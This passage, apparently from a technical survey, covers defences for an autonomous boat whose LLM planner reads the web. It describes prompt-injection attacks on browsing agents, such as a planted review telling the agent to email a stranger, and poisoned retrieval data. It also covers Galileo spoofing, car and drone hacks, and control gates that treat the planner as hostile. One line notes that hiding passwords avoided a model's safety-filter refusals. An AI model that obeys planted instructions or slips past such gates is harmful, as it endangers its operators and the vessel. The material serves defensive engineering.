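The agent failed most of the tasks even without an attack, so the small loss is weak evidence of how a more capable agent would do. Pop-ups are also an easy case for a defence that removes whatever the task doesn't need. Prismata isn't meant to stop a fake review from misleading an agent whose task is to read reviews.

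In matched runs of 20 tasks, Prismata raised model costs from $1.11 to $1.62. The total time spent on model requests rose from about 1,650 seconds to about 4,130, although some requests ran at the same time.

### How SPIDES decides what to hide

SPIDES combines masking with labels like those of FIDES. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators label the elements on their pages. Each element has an integrity label *I*, either trusted or untrusted, and a set *R* of those who may read it. The planner's context, meaning everything it has seen so far, also has a label (*I*_ctx, *R*_ctx). It starts as trusted and readable by anyone. SPIDES replaces an element with a variable if

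(*I*_ctx = trusted and *I* = untrusted) or *R*_ctx ⊄ *R*.

The first condition hides strangers' text from a planner that has not yet read any. The second hides private data while the context is still classed as readable by a wider group. Zverev and colleagues illustrate the rule with a page from an online shop that sells earphones, where a review contains a planted instruction to email a stranger.

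| Element | Label | At first | After the planner reveals the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name and price, £79.00 | Trusted, anyone may read | Shown | Shown |
| Customer review | Untrusted, anyone may read | Hidden as var_2 | Hidden as var_2 |
| Saved card ending in 4471 | Trusted, only the user and the shop may read | Hidden as var_3 | Shown |

At first *R*_ctx contains everyone, which is not a subset of "the user and the shop", so SPIDES hides the card. If the planner asks to see the card, *R*_ctx shrinks to the user and the shop, the second condition no longer applies, and the card appears. The review stays hidden because the context is still trusted. Revealing the review too would make the context permanently untrusted. As in FIDES, the planner can avoid this by leaving the hidden text to a reader.

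The labels then determine what the planner may do without asking:

- **On a trusted site**, where the user may have an account, it can click, open a page or submit a form only if nothing untrusted is in its context or in what it is sending.
- **On any other site**, it can do these things if that same condition holds, or if everything private involved may go to that site. This also applies to typing without submitting, on every site.
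- **Running its own code** in a page is never allowed.

SPIDES requires the user's approval for any action that fails the test. The planner can buy the earphones without approval if its context includes only the price, but not if it also includes the review. In the social network attack, the planted message makes the context untrusted, so SPIDES stops the click that would save the new profile.

Under the second rule, SPIDES lets the planner type the card number into any website as long as the planner has read nothing untrusted. No attacker can have caused this, but the planner could still do it by mistake.

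### The SPIDES experiment

To test the system, the team built MicroNet, a closed web of 28 sites and 470 pages that includes a shop, a social network and a search engine. It has 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which require carrying data between sites, and 56 attacks. Half the attacks are meant to make the agent do something harmful, and half are meant to steal data. The malicious content is planted on attackers' own sites, in users' posts on trusted sites, or in frames such as advertisements.

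Fifty of the attacks simulate the worst case for the model. As soon as planted text reaches the planner, the test software replaces the planner's choice with the actions the attacker wants, which the defence then either stops or fails to stop. The other six attacks supply false data and let the model make its own decisions. The team ran everything five times with each of five models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra) and three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5). The table gives the range of the five models' averages.

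| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% | None |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% | 0.22 |
| Masking | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% | None |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% | 1.84 |

Every attack that succeeded against masking used false data. An extended version of masking has the reader return hidden text, as in SPIDES. It also blocked every attack, but it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES on every model.

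Compared with an undefended agent, SPIDES completed about 5 percentage points fewer tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, 7 fewer with Sonnet 5 and 11 fewer with GPT-5.6 Terra. The two performed about equally with Opus 5, and with Opus 5.5 SPIDES completed 67.1% of tasks while the undefended agent completed 58.2%. Anthropic's safety filters had refused some tasks that involved passwords, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding the passwords from the main model. The results with the other three models are therefore a better measure of how much the protection reduces task completion. SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated cost per task, from a range of $0.17 to $0.66 to a range of $0.37 to $1.42.

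The figures for the undefended agent mostly measure how often it came across the planted text, since the attacker then took over automatically. They don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. In Anthropic's own browser test, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, while the corresponding figure in MicroNet is about 72%. Because the takeover was automatic, the zero for SPIDES mainly confirms that the software enforces its rules. The advantage of SPIDES over training is that the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists.

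### What the zero depends on

SPIDES's result depends on the person who answers its requests. Its evaluation simulated an ideal user, who approved every harmless request and refused any that an attacker had influenced. Willison's doubts about people who click "OK" without reading also apply here. If the boat had to look up 20 things in nine days, at 1.84 approvals each, it would send about 37 requests, some in the middle of the night. SOPGuard requests approval far less often, but it let more than half the attacks through.

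The labels are a larger problem. On a site that the user has listed as trusted, SPIDES treats any element without a label as trusted and public. If the boat's operator listed a harbour site without labels, SPIDES would trust every comment on it, and the planner would read the planted instruction. Leaving the site off the list hides everything on the page, including the comments. It also makes SPIDES treat the site's private data as public and clicks on the site as harmless, which is dangerous if the boat has an account there. The operator of a trusted site must also be honest, because they could label an attack as trusted.

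The boat's operator could write the labels instead. Nikolić and colleagues did this for GitLab with a proxy that adds them to each page on its way to the browser, and the boat already needs a proxy for its allowlist. At 15 to 30 rules per site, a dozen harbour sites would take 180 to 360 rules, and SPIDES would need more for private data. Someone would have to check the rules whenever a harbour redesigned its pages. This seems feasible for a boat that uses the same few sites on every trip, but not for an agent that may need any page on the web.

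SPIDES and Prismata work from a text outline of the page, so neither covers agents that look at screenshots. Masking removes untrusted parts before the browser draws the page, so it can handle pictures too.

The SPIDES team tested SPIDES on a web it built itself, with the correct label on every element, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when labels are missing or wrong, as they would be on most of today's web. In 41 of the 56 tasks, the planner could choose its actions without knowing any untrusted or private data. Zverev is a lead author of both the SPIDES and the masking papers, so the comparison between them isn't independent.

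SPIDES also controls only what the planner does in the browser, but the boat's most dangerous commands go to the autopilot. If the designers applied the trusted-site rule to steering too, the boat would have the same problem as with Dongol's fence, except that a person could approve each change of course.

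## Can the system tell true data from false?

Suppose the survey boat downloads a chart correction that gives the depth over a rock as nine metres, when it is really two. A sandbox and a separated planner both let the correction through, because it contains no code or instructions and the depth has the right type. The planner then steers over the rock, because the operator wants it to use chart corrections. A false forecast or closure notice gets through the same way.

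The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the air force, defines corruption of an AI system to include manipulated data as well as manipulated hardware or software. Filters that look for suspicious documents are little help against manipulated data. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives the example of two documents, one placing Mount Everest between Nepal and Tibet and the other in Spain. Both are on the right subject and in the right form, so a filter that checks only whether a document fits the question can't identify the false one.

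### What authentication proves

When the boat opens an encrypted connection to the hydrographic office, which publishes the charts, the office's server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The two computers then agree on a shared key, which lets them detect any change made to the data in transit. The connection confirms that a chart correction came from the office's server, but not how it got there. An intruder with an employee's password could have uploaded it.

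A digital signature shows who signed a file, regardless of which server delivers it. The office signs a hash of the correction with a private key, and the boat checks the signature with a public key that the operator loaded in port. An operator can sign a mission file in the same way. If the office keeps its signing key off the web server, someone who breaks into the server can't sign a false correction, but can still send the boat last year's correction, which has a valid signature and doesn't show a ship that sank in March.

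The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing software updates, guards against old versions too. If the office used it for chart corrections, the boat would take these steps:

1. Check for a new root file, which lists the keys that may sign everything else. The boat accepts a new one only if enough holders of both the old and the new root keys have signed it.
2. Download the timestamp file, which identifies the latest snapshot file and expires soon, perhaps after a day.
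3. Download the snapshot file, which gives the current version number of each list of corrections.
4. Download the list, which gives the length and hash of every correction.
5. Download the correction and compare it with the list.

The boat rejects any file that has expired or has a lower version number than one it has already accepted. Someone who blocks new corrections can therefore hide them only until the timestamp expires, after which the boat can detect that its information is out of date. The office can keep three signing keys offline and require signatures from two of them on the list, so that one stolen key is not enough. The timestamp key has to be online because it is used for signing every day. A thief who has only that key can't add a false correction, but can keep making the last snapshot the boat received appear current.

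If an employee of the office types 9 instead of 2, all these checks will still succeed. The checks also need a correct clock to recognise an expired file, and boats commonly set their clocks by satellite.

### Authenticated satellite navigation

A navigation satellite broadcasts a message that describes its orbit and clock, along with a known code. The receiver measures when the code arrives to work out its distance from the satellite, and uses several such distances to calculate its own position. Ordinary civilian signals have no protection, so an attacker with a radio transmitter can imitate both the message and the code.

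Europe's Galileo system now authenticates the message through a service called OSNMA. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GalSAS-SDR-SIM*, describe how it works. The satellite computes a short tag

tag = truncate(MAC(*K*, *m*)),

where *m* contains the navigation data, the satellite's identity and the time, and *K* is a key that the satellite has not yet published. MAC stands for message authentication code, a function that nobody can compute without the key. The satellite broadcasts the data and the tag, and the receiver stores them. Later the satellite broadcasts *K*. The receiver confirms that *K* belongs to a chain of keys whose starting point Galileo has signed, computes the tag itself and compares the two.

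A forger can't produce a valid tag until *K* is public, and by then a receiver whose clock is roughly correct will reject the forged message as late. If an attacker has set the receiver's clock far enough back, a message forged with a published key appears to arrive on time. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) proposes three attacks that pass the receiver's time check, one by replaying messages and two by forging them.

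An attacker can also change a signal's arrival time without altering its message. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a signal that arrives a microsecond late makes its satellite seem 300 metres farther away. An attacker who shifts the signals by different amounts can change the boat's apparent position while every tag remains valid.

Galileo is developing a second service to authenticate the code as well. The receiver downloads encrypted fragments of a secret code in advance and records the satellite's signal at set times. When OSNMA publishes the key, the receiver decrypts a fragment and checks that the recording contains it at the expected delay. Wang and colleagues say a receiver may download the fragments before operation, so the boat could perhaps load them in port. But someone who relays the real signal from another place doesn't have to predict the code. *Cryptography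 Is Not Enough* (2022) is about such relay attacks on authenticated signals.

### Asking several sources

The boat can also compare what different sources say. Search assistants commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question from passages returned by a search. If the model reads ten passages together, one false passage can determine the answer.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, designed RobustRAG to prevent this. The model answers the question from each passage separately, so a false passage can corrupt only one of the ten answers. For a multiple-choice question, ordinary code then counts the votes. For short answers, the code counts keywords instead, so that "Everest" and "Mount Everest" can count as the same answer. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough of the answers, and the model writes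 a final answer from those keywords alone. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word when it reads each passage separately, so one passage can add at most 1 to a word's total.

Suppose nine sources report on the boat's east channel, and seven say it is open while two say it is closed. If an attacker alters one of the seven, "open" loses a vote and "closed" gains one. After two alterations the vote is 5 to 4, and the result stands. After three it is 4 to 5. In general, if the leading answer has *a* votes, the next has *b*, and the attacker alters *t* sources, the leader is certain to survive only if

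*a* − *t* > *b* + *t*, or *a* − *b* > 2*t*.

The winning answer's lead must exceed twice the number of altered sources. If the attacker can only add sources, the lead must exceed the number added, so a 7-to-2 majority would survive four additions. But a search that always returns nine results drops a genuine page for each false one it adds. Xiang and colleagues therefore count the lead among the genuine answers that remain.

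In tests with one malicious passage in ten, the system was guaranteed to answer 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly, whatever the malicious passage contained and however much the attacker knew about the defence. For short-answer questions, the guarantee covered only 26% to 38%. When the attacker could alter any one of the original passages instead of adding one, the multiple-choice figure for Mistral-7B fell from 71% to 59%. Actual attacks did less damage than these guarantees allow for. On one set of short-answer questions, false passages got the undefended Mistral model to give the attacker's answer 80% of the time, and the defended versions 11% or 15% of the time.

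RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long per question as ordinary RAG. It also loses information, especially from long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) tested RobustRAG's keyword version on GPT-4o-mini, a newer model than those in the original tests. Without any attack, the keyword version scored 71% on recent news questions, compared with 77% for ordinary RAG. On short biographies, it scored 61.2 out of 100, compared with 81 for ordinary RAG.

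Shen's team reduced this loss by keeping whole documents. Their system has the model answer from each document, uses a second model to find contradictions between the answers, and keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked search results. The corresponding scores were 76% and 80.1. The main guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are corrupt and that the second model rarely misses a contradiction.

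The two teams disagree about whether to trust search rankings. Shen and colleagues rely on them because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate their results. Xiang and colleagues ignore rankings and dates because attackers can manipulate both. Their caution seems wiser for the boat. Few genuine pages discuss the depth of a channel at a small harbour, so an attacker would have little competition for the top places.

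The system can combine wave heights and other numbers without a language model. If five services forecast waves of 4.6, 4.8, 5.0, 5.1 and, falsely, 1.0 metres, the average is 4.1 but the median is 4.8. As long as fewer than half the values are false, the median stays within the range of the genuine ones. *PRA-RAG* (2026) presents a comparable guarantee for text, proving a limit on how far false passages can shift the meaning of the combined result.

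### Copies and newly made sources

Voting protects the boat only if the sources' errors are independent. Suppose nine sites each have a 5% chance of publishing a false closure. If their errors are independent, at least five sites will be wrong about once in 30,000 times, but if all nine copy the same notice, they will all be wrong one time in 20.

Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample lacked many of the originals. They then gave four models false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

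| Model | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | The same three, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models, which are the kind the boat could run on board, treated copies of a report as confirmation even when a note said they were copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro made good use of the note, but the boat's software would have to identify the copies before it could write one. Without the note, rewording the report was enough to convince Gemini 2.5 Pro every time. These reports were about invented people, so the models had no other knowledge to check them against. The three larger models were much harder to persuade of false claims that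 contradicted known facts.

A program can group the copies and show the model only one from each group. In a test with claims inserted into real articles, this reduced phi4's acceptance of copied lies from 57–67% to 9%. When the copies were reworded and included invented details, acceptance fell only to 34%. Comparing the wording of articles catches light edits but missed all 200 rewrites by each of three language models, so the team added a check for new names in each report. This check identified most machine rewrites but only 17% of the real articles that drew on a shared source in other ways.

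Shared mistakes are another clue that one source has copied another. *Data Fusion* (2015) explains that a question usually has one true answer and many possible false ones, so two independent sources will often agree on the truth but seldom on the same error. If two pilotage sites give the same wrong radio channel for a harbour, one has probably copied the other. The boat can use this clue only if it knows some of the right answers, and an attacker who makes no incidental mistakes won't leave it.

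Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows that no method based on the reports alone can always distinguish copying from confirmation, because the same set of reports could arise either way. He defines a report *Z* as adding nothing to the existing reports *R* about an unknown fact Θ if

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0,

that is, if someone who has already read *R* learns nothing more about Θ from *Z*. In his experiment, language models wrote between one and 32 reports from a single invented document, and a program combined them as if they were independent. The range it gave for the answer contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32. The extra reports made the program more confident without making it more accurate.

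Adding more readers on the boat would not fix this fault if they all read the same notice. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that a group of agents sharing one feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when they voted and when another model reviewed their conclusions, even though the reviewer could see the original material.

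Attackers can register new websites for a few dollars each and fill them using a language model, so they don't need to corrupt existing sources. According to Metales and colleagues, sites that collude without copying each other remain an unsolved problem. Newer defences still depend on a limit to the number of bad sources. For example, *RAGSentinel* (2026) filters out documents that a model flags as unusual, but its guarantee holds only if most of the documents aren't malicious.

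The boat's operator can set that limit by choosing the sources in port. The system then leaves new websites out of the vote, and an attacker has to compromise sites on the list. Including the official site also helps, because no model in Zscaler's test accepted the fake DeBank site when the real one was available. The list of independent sources may be short, though, because many weather sites repackage forecasts from the same few centres, and a single survey may be the only source for a harbour's depths. When there is only one source, the system has nothing to compare it with, and the operator should record it as one source, however many sites repeat it.

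### What the boat can measure

The boat can check downloaded data against its own instruments, which don't depend on the internet. If the forecast predicts calm but the barometer falls by more than six hectopascals in three hours ("falling very rapidly" in British shipping forecasts), the planner should stop relying on the forecast. If a chart correction gives a depth of nine metres where the sonar measured two the day before, allowing for the tide, the boat should keep clear of the spot.

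Ordinary code can check data against physical limits and catch false values before any instrument does. A boat with a top speed of four metres per second can't move more than 40 metres through the water in ten seconds, so if its satellite position jumps by 500 metres in that time, something is wrong.

A patient attacker can stay within the limits by shifting the boat's apparent position slowly. A shift of a tenth of a metre per second would look like a weak current but add up to 8.6 kilometres a day. To detect this, the boat needs a reference that doesn't drift with the false signal, such as the shape of a stretch of seabed it has already mapped or a radar bearing on a lighthouse.

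The boat's instruments also measure only present conditions nearby. The barometer gives little warning of a storm three days away, the sonar can't measure a channel the boat hasn't reached, and nothing on board can confirm that a harbour has closed. The National Academies add that an adversary can alter what a sensor detects without breaking into the system, and that AI models can't reliably recognise data unlike their training data. The Academies recommend separate monitors that check an AI component while it runs and act if its performance gets worse.

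### Acting when the evidence conflicts

If two forecasts disagree and the barometer doesn't settle the matter, the boat still has to do something. Comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes is more useful than trying to decide which forecast is true. Let *c* be the cost of taking shelter unnecessarily, *L* the cost of losing the boat, and *p* the chance of losing it by staying out. The boat should shelter if

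*p* × *L* > *c*.

If losing half a day of surveying costs $4,000 and the boat is worth $800,000, the boat should shelter whenever the chance of losing it by staying out exceeds 0.5%. When two normally reliable forecasts disagree and one predicts a severe gale, the risk could easily be that high.

The rule lets an attacker easily waste the boat's time, because one false gale warning a day could keep it in shelter for most of the mission. Requiring a second source before sheltering would reduce the time lost to false warnings, but would also delay the response to a real gale that only one service had predicted. The operator could instead let the boat shelter on a single warning and report that its sources conflict, so that a person ashore can call the forecaster and drop a source that has repeatedly been wrong.

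The safe choice also depends on where the boat is. In open water, it can wait outside the harbour if it receives a doubtful closure notice. In a narrow channel with the tide running, waiting may be more dangerous than continuing. The designers therefore have to choose a default action for each part of the route before departure, and check that the boat has enough fuel and reliable enough charts to carry it out without the link.

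## If the networked part is taken over, can the vehicle and its mission be protected?

Any of the defences described so far can fail, so the survey boat's designers should also plan for an attacker who controls both the modem software and the planner. Such an attacker can run any code in those parts and propose any course. Even then, the boat must not sink or run aground, and it should keep to the mission the operator ordered.

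### What happened to cars

A modern car contains 30 to 100 small computers, which exchange messages over shared networks called CAN buses. In 2010, Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that these networks were all connected, and that anyone who plugged into the diagnostic port under the steering wheel could replace the software on any computer in the car. A year later, Kohno and Savage did the same without touching the car. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes four routes they used. One was a song that played normally on a PC but exploited a buffer overflow in the car's CD player.

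In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee through flaws in its telematics unit, which connects the car to outside services over the mobile phone network. While a reporter drove the Jeep on a highway, they changed the air conditioning, radio and wipers, then disabled the transmission, and the car slowed to a crawl. The demonstration led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

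If the boat's modem, planner and autopilot shared a network like this, an attacker who controlled the modem could send rudder commands directly, bypassing any checks on the planner. Putting the autopilot on a separate computer would help, as would a separation kernel, which divides one computer in a similar way.

### How a separation kernel divides a computer

*High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2017) surveys about twenty separation kernels. Each divides the machine into partitions with their own memory and devices. Data can pass between partitions only through channels the designers have authorised. The kernel also gives each partition set periods on shared resources such as the processor, so a hostile program in an endless loop can't keep the autopilot from running. Device drivers and file systems stay outside the kernel, which usually has fewer than 10,000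 lines of code.

On the boat, one partition could run the gate, a small program that checks every action the planner proposes and contains no language model.

| Partition | What it can change outside its own memory |
|---|---|
| Modem software | A buffer of incoming text for the planner |
| Planner and reader | A buffer of requests for the modem, and a buffer of proposed actions for the gate |
| Gate | A buffer of commands for the autopilot |
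| Autopilot | The rudder and throttle, and a buffer of position reports for the gate and the planner |

The kernel with the most extensive proofs is seL4, which is free to use. Its developers proved that its code does what its specification requires, and then that it keeps partitions apart. Let *W*(*p*) be everything that partition *p* has permission to change. Whenever *p* runs and takes the system from state *s* to state *s′*,

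*s′*(*r*) = *s*(*r*) for every memory region *r* outside *W*(*p*).

This holds whatever code *p* runs. A second theorem guarantees that *p* never gains a permission that the designers' policy doesn't allow. A third, which covers reading, guarantees that information travels only along the permitted channels. The boat's planner can therefore influence the autopilot only through the gate. The boat still lacks noninterference from the internet to the controller, because the designers deliberately left that one path open.

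Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct, with about 480,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of code. Designers can reuse the result, so the boat's operator would not have to repeat that work.

The US National Security Agency published security requirements for separation kernels in 2007. It withdrew the document in 2011, but Zhao and colleagues report that the agency still recommended such kernels for security-critical systems. They add that the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, requires mathematical methods of this kind for its highest evaluation levels.

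### What the proofs assume

The proofs concern a mathematical model of the computer, so they protect the boat only if the real computer matches the model. The seL4 website lists the assumptions, which cover the hardware, the start-up code, some hand-written low-level code and direct memory access. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, says the unproved parts have been thoroughly reviewed but may still contain faults. The compiler is less of a concern because, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool checks the finished machine code on some types of processor, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate the proof there unnoticed.

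The assumption about direct memory access is probably the most important one for the boat. Direct memory access lets a device write to memory without going through the processor. A modem under an attacker's control could use it to overwrite the autopilot's memory, and the theorem about *W*(*p*) would not apply. Many computers have a component that restricts each device to certain regions of memory, but the designers have to switch it on and set it up correctly. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where seL4 began, presented its proof about information flow for a system with direct memory access disabled and no interrupts, the signals devices use to get the processor's attention. Without interrupts, the boat's software would have to check the modem at regular intervals.

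None of the proofs covers timing. Partitions that share a processor also share its cache, a small fast memory, so the time one partition's memory requests take can reveal something about another partition. Sison (2026) cites tests in which an x86 processor and two Arm platforms offered no way to clear many of the components that partitions share, so some timing channels could not be closed. A hostile planner can't turn the rudder this way, but it might obtain part of a secret key, so the boat's keys would be safer on a separate chip.

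The designers can also make mistakes in how they divide the system. If they give the modem software access to the autopilot's memory, the kernel will allow it. A system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and permissions, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by seL4's developers. The developers built a tool that generates the settings from a diagram of partitions and channels and proves that the settings match the diagram. Another proof covers a precise model of the program that applies the settings at start-up, but not the code that runs.

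### The HACMS attacks

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tried this approach on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed the programme, report that it began with an attack by a red team of professional testers, who had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The testers connected to an ordinary quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves. In 2013 they also gained enough access to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots, that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

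The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in languages that rule out memory errors such as buffer overflows. They proved that the aircraft would discard any message that was malformed or didn't come from an authorised sender. The red team spent another six weeks attacking it, again with access to all the source code, and found no way to disrupt it by radio.

For the next round, the quadcopter got a second computer, so that it had two like the helicopter. A flight computer kept it stable, while a mission computer running seL4 handled communication and flight plans. One partition of the mission computer held the trusted code, and the other held Linux, a camera application and the Wi-Fi link. The researchers gave the red team administrator rights in the Linux partition, as if an attack there had already succeeded. After six weeks, the red team had not broken out of the partition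 or affected either aircraft's flight. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the camera application without affecting anything critical to flight.

In February 2017, the helicopter flew a course in Arizona while its mission computer was under attack from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick that someone had inserted during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems but didn't affect the flight. The safety pilot never touched the controls, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. DARPA (2025) says two test pilots were on board.

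This is unusually good evidence, because the attackers had full documentation and began inside the system, and the same team had defeated the unprotected versions. Still, six weeks without a successful attack doesn't prove that one is impossible. The tests also excluded radio jamming, attacks on the hardware and, until the last phase, attackers with physical access. Someone with nine days to attack an unattended boat at sea may use methods that the tests excluded.

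Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports a demonstration that shows how much a vehicle's protection depends on the boundary between partitions. The red team used an unprotected Wi-Fi link to get into the Linux virtual machine that ran a quadcopter's camera. The team then exploited a flaw in the memory protection to reach and overwrite the drone's encryption keys. In the seL4 design, only one trusted component can access the keys.

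Partitions can also interfere with each other over a shared network. The quadcopter's computers were connected by a CAN bus, on which the message with the lowest identifying number goes first. A hostile device could send an endless stream of low-numbered messages and keep all others off the bus. *Split, Send, Reassemble* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2017) describes a gateway that prevents this. It passes only well-formed messages from the untrusted device to permitted destinations, and ensures that their numbers give them lower priority than safety-critical messages.

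They also found a problem that can occur without an attacker. Each computer typically has room for three outgoing messages. If three unimportant ones fill that space while a camera keeps the bus busy with more urgent traffic, a new emergency command can't join the queue. The researchers added a software layer that replaces one of the unimportant messages with the emergency command. On the boat, a "hard to port" command could get stuck in the same way.

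On the boat, the compromised partition contains the planner, whereas on the HACMS aircraft it ran a camera, and a trusted mission manager checked the camera's data before using them. Cofer (2022) describes a surveillance drone that is more like the boat. Its mission planner is older software on Linux, which the designers enclosed in a virtual machine and surrounded with new high-assurance components. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran a drone's autonomy software in a virtual machine on seL4, in a laboratory test with real computing hardware and a simulated aircraft. In designs like these, safety depends on what the surrounding components let through.

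### Correct commands that wreck the vehicle

The channel from the planner to the autopilot has to carry steering commands, and a correctly formed command can still sink the boat. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in drones that use MAVLink, a common protocol with more than 300 commands. The paper assumes the attacker controls the operator's ground station and some of the software on the drone, but not the flight control software. The attacker's commands are therefore properly authenticated, so a system that checks only format and sender would obey them.

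One of their examples concerns PX4, a widely used autopilot. Its operator can change the maximum pitch rate, which limits how fast the drone may tip forwards or backwards. The default is 220 degrees a second, and PX4 accepts values up to 1,800. But earlier research by Kim and colleagues found that a pitch rate of 221 degrees a second caused a crash when two other pitch settings were high, even though all the values were within their permitted ranges. The drone may fly normally after the change until a gust of wind makes it lose control.

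The second example involves ArduPilot, another common autopilot. Its documentation states that the drone must not be climbing when the parachute opens, but the software didn't enforce this, and researchers were able to open the parachute during a climb. In the third example, a real incident, a pilot had trouble uploading a list of waypoints and sent a second mission. Partway through the second mission, the drone began to follow waypoints from the first, which the pilot thought it had discarded.

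Amorim and colleagues combine seL4 with a monitor called DATUM. The network software runs in its own partition and can only place decoded messages in a shared buffer. The monitor checks each message against rules about its values, the drone's state and the order of commands, and passes on only those that comply. The partition prevents an attacker who has taken over the network software from bypassing the monitor, which is still needed because the attacker can place harmful commands in the buffer.

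Writing the rules is difficult. For the pitch rate *n*, the paper suggests a formula of the form

*n* ≤ (*m*₁ × *P*) × (*m*₂ × *R*) × (*m*₃ × *F*),

where *P*, *R* and *F* are the other pitch settings and each *m* is an adjustable weight. Taken literally, this can't be the right rule. The default value of *F* is zero, so the right-hand side is zero and the monitor would reject even the default pitch rate. With positive weights, the limit also rises as the other settings rise, although high settings are what made 221 degrees a second dangerous. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows how easily a plausible rule can be wrong, and an engineer would have to test the real one against many combinations.

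The team ran the system in simulation on a standard 25-waypoint course. The table shows what it cost.

| Autopilot | Set-up | Memory | Average message delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot | Linux only | 38.5 MB | 3.4 ms |
| ArduPilot | With partitions | 71.2 MB | 3.8 ms |
| ArduPilot | With partitions and monitor | 85.3 MB | 4.1 ms |
| PX4 | Linux only | 89.7 MB | 1.0 ms |
| PX4 | With partitions | 121.1 MB | 6.7 ms |
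| PX4 | With partitions and monitor | 135.1 MB | 6.9 ms |

The monitor itself added only about a quarter of a millisecond. PX4's delay grew almost sevenfold, mainly because of how the partitions exchange messages. Amorim and colleagues think they could improve this exchange. A delay of seven milliseconds wouldn't matter to a boat that takes several seconds to turn.

The evidence that the monitor stops attacks is weak. The team sent it the messages for each of the three examples, and it detected all three. But they had written the rules with these attacks in mind, and they don't report looking for others that would get past it. They also didn't measure how often the monitor blocks legitimate commands, though they mention that a skilled pilot might break the rules by opening a parachute to avoid a head-on crash.

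For the boat, the gate could enforce a minimum depth, a maximum speed close to shore, a limit on how often the engine may stop, and a geofence, which is a boundary that the boat must not cross whatever the planner proposes. The HACMS team added a geofence to both aircraft and protected it with seL4. In their final demonstration, neither a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera with malware installed could make the helicopter leave its permitted area. But a geofence relies on an accurate position, and a false satellite signal that stays within plausible limits could lead the boat across the boundary without the gate detecting it.

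### Safe but not authorised

A hostile planner can obey every safety rule and still ruin the mission, for example by surveying a different stretch of seabed. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) calls this safety-compliant mission hijacking. In its example, a hospital robot has been ordered to take medicine to Nurse Station 101. A printed notice, like the signs that misled robots in the tests described earlier, says the station is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The route to Station 103 is safe, so a safety check lets the robot take it.

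Their system, AuthGuard-R, requires the operator to sign the mission before it starts. The signature covers a structured record, because ordinary sentences are too ambiguous for a program to enforce. The record names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, the numerical limits and the expiry time. Each field has a list of sources that may change it. Part of the boat's record and its rules might look like this:

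| Field | Value | Who or what may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey area | The client's stretch of seabed | The operator, with a new signature |
| Permitted harbours | Home port and two named shelters | The operator, with a new signature |
| Maximum survey speed | Three metres a second | The operator, with a new signature |
| Current position | Updated continuously | The boat's trusted position system |
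| Reports of closures and hazards | Updated during the mission | Web pages and messages, as information only |

The planner can read a notice that a shelter has closed and propose another harbour, but the notice can't add that harbour to the list. The labels in FIDES similarly record where data came from. AuthGuard-R applies this idea at the last step before the machine moves, and assumes that an attacker may control the planner completely.

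When the planner proposes an action, the authorisation gate does the following:

1. It checks the operator's signature, and that the mission has not expired or already ended.
2. It checks that the mission is for this vehicle. A mission signed for a small boat shouldn't work on a larger one.
3. It compares the action, its place and its numbers with the signed record, and checks where each value came from.
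4. If the action is risky, it checks for further signatures, for example from a supervisor.
5. It records the decision in a log.

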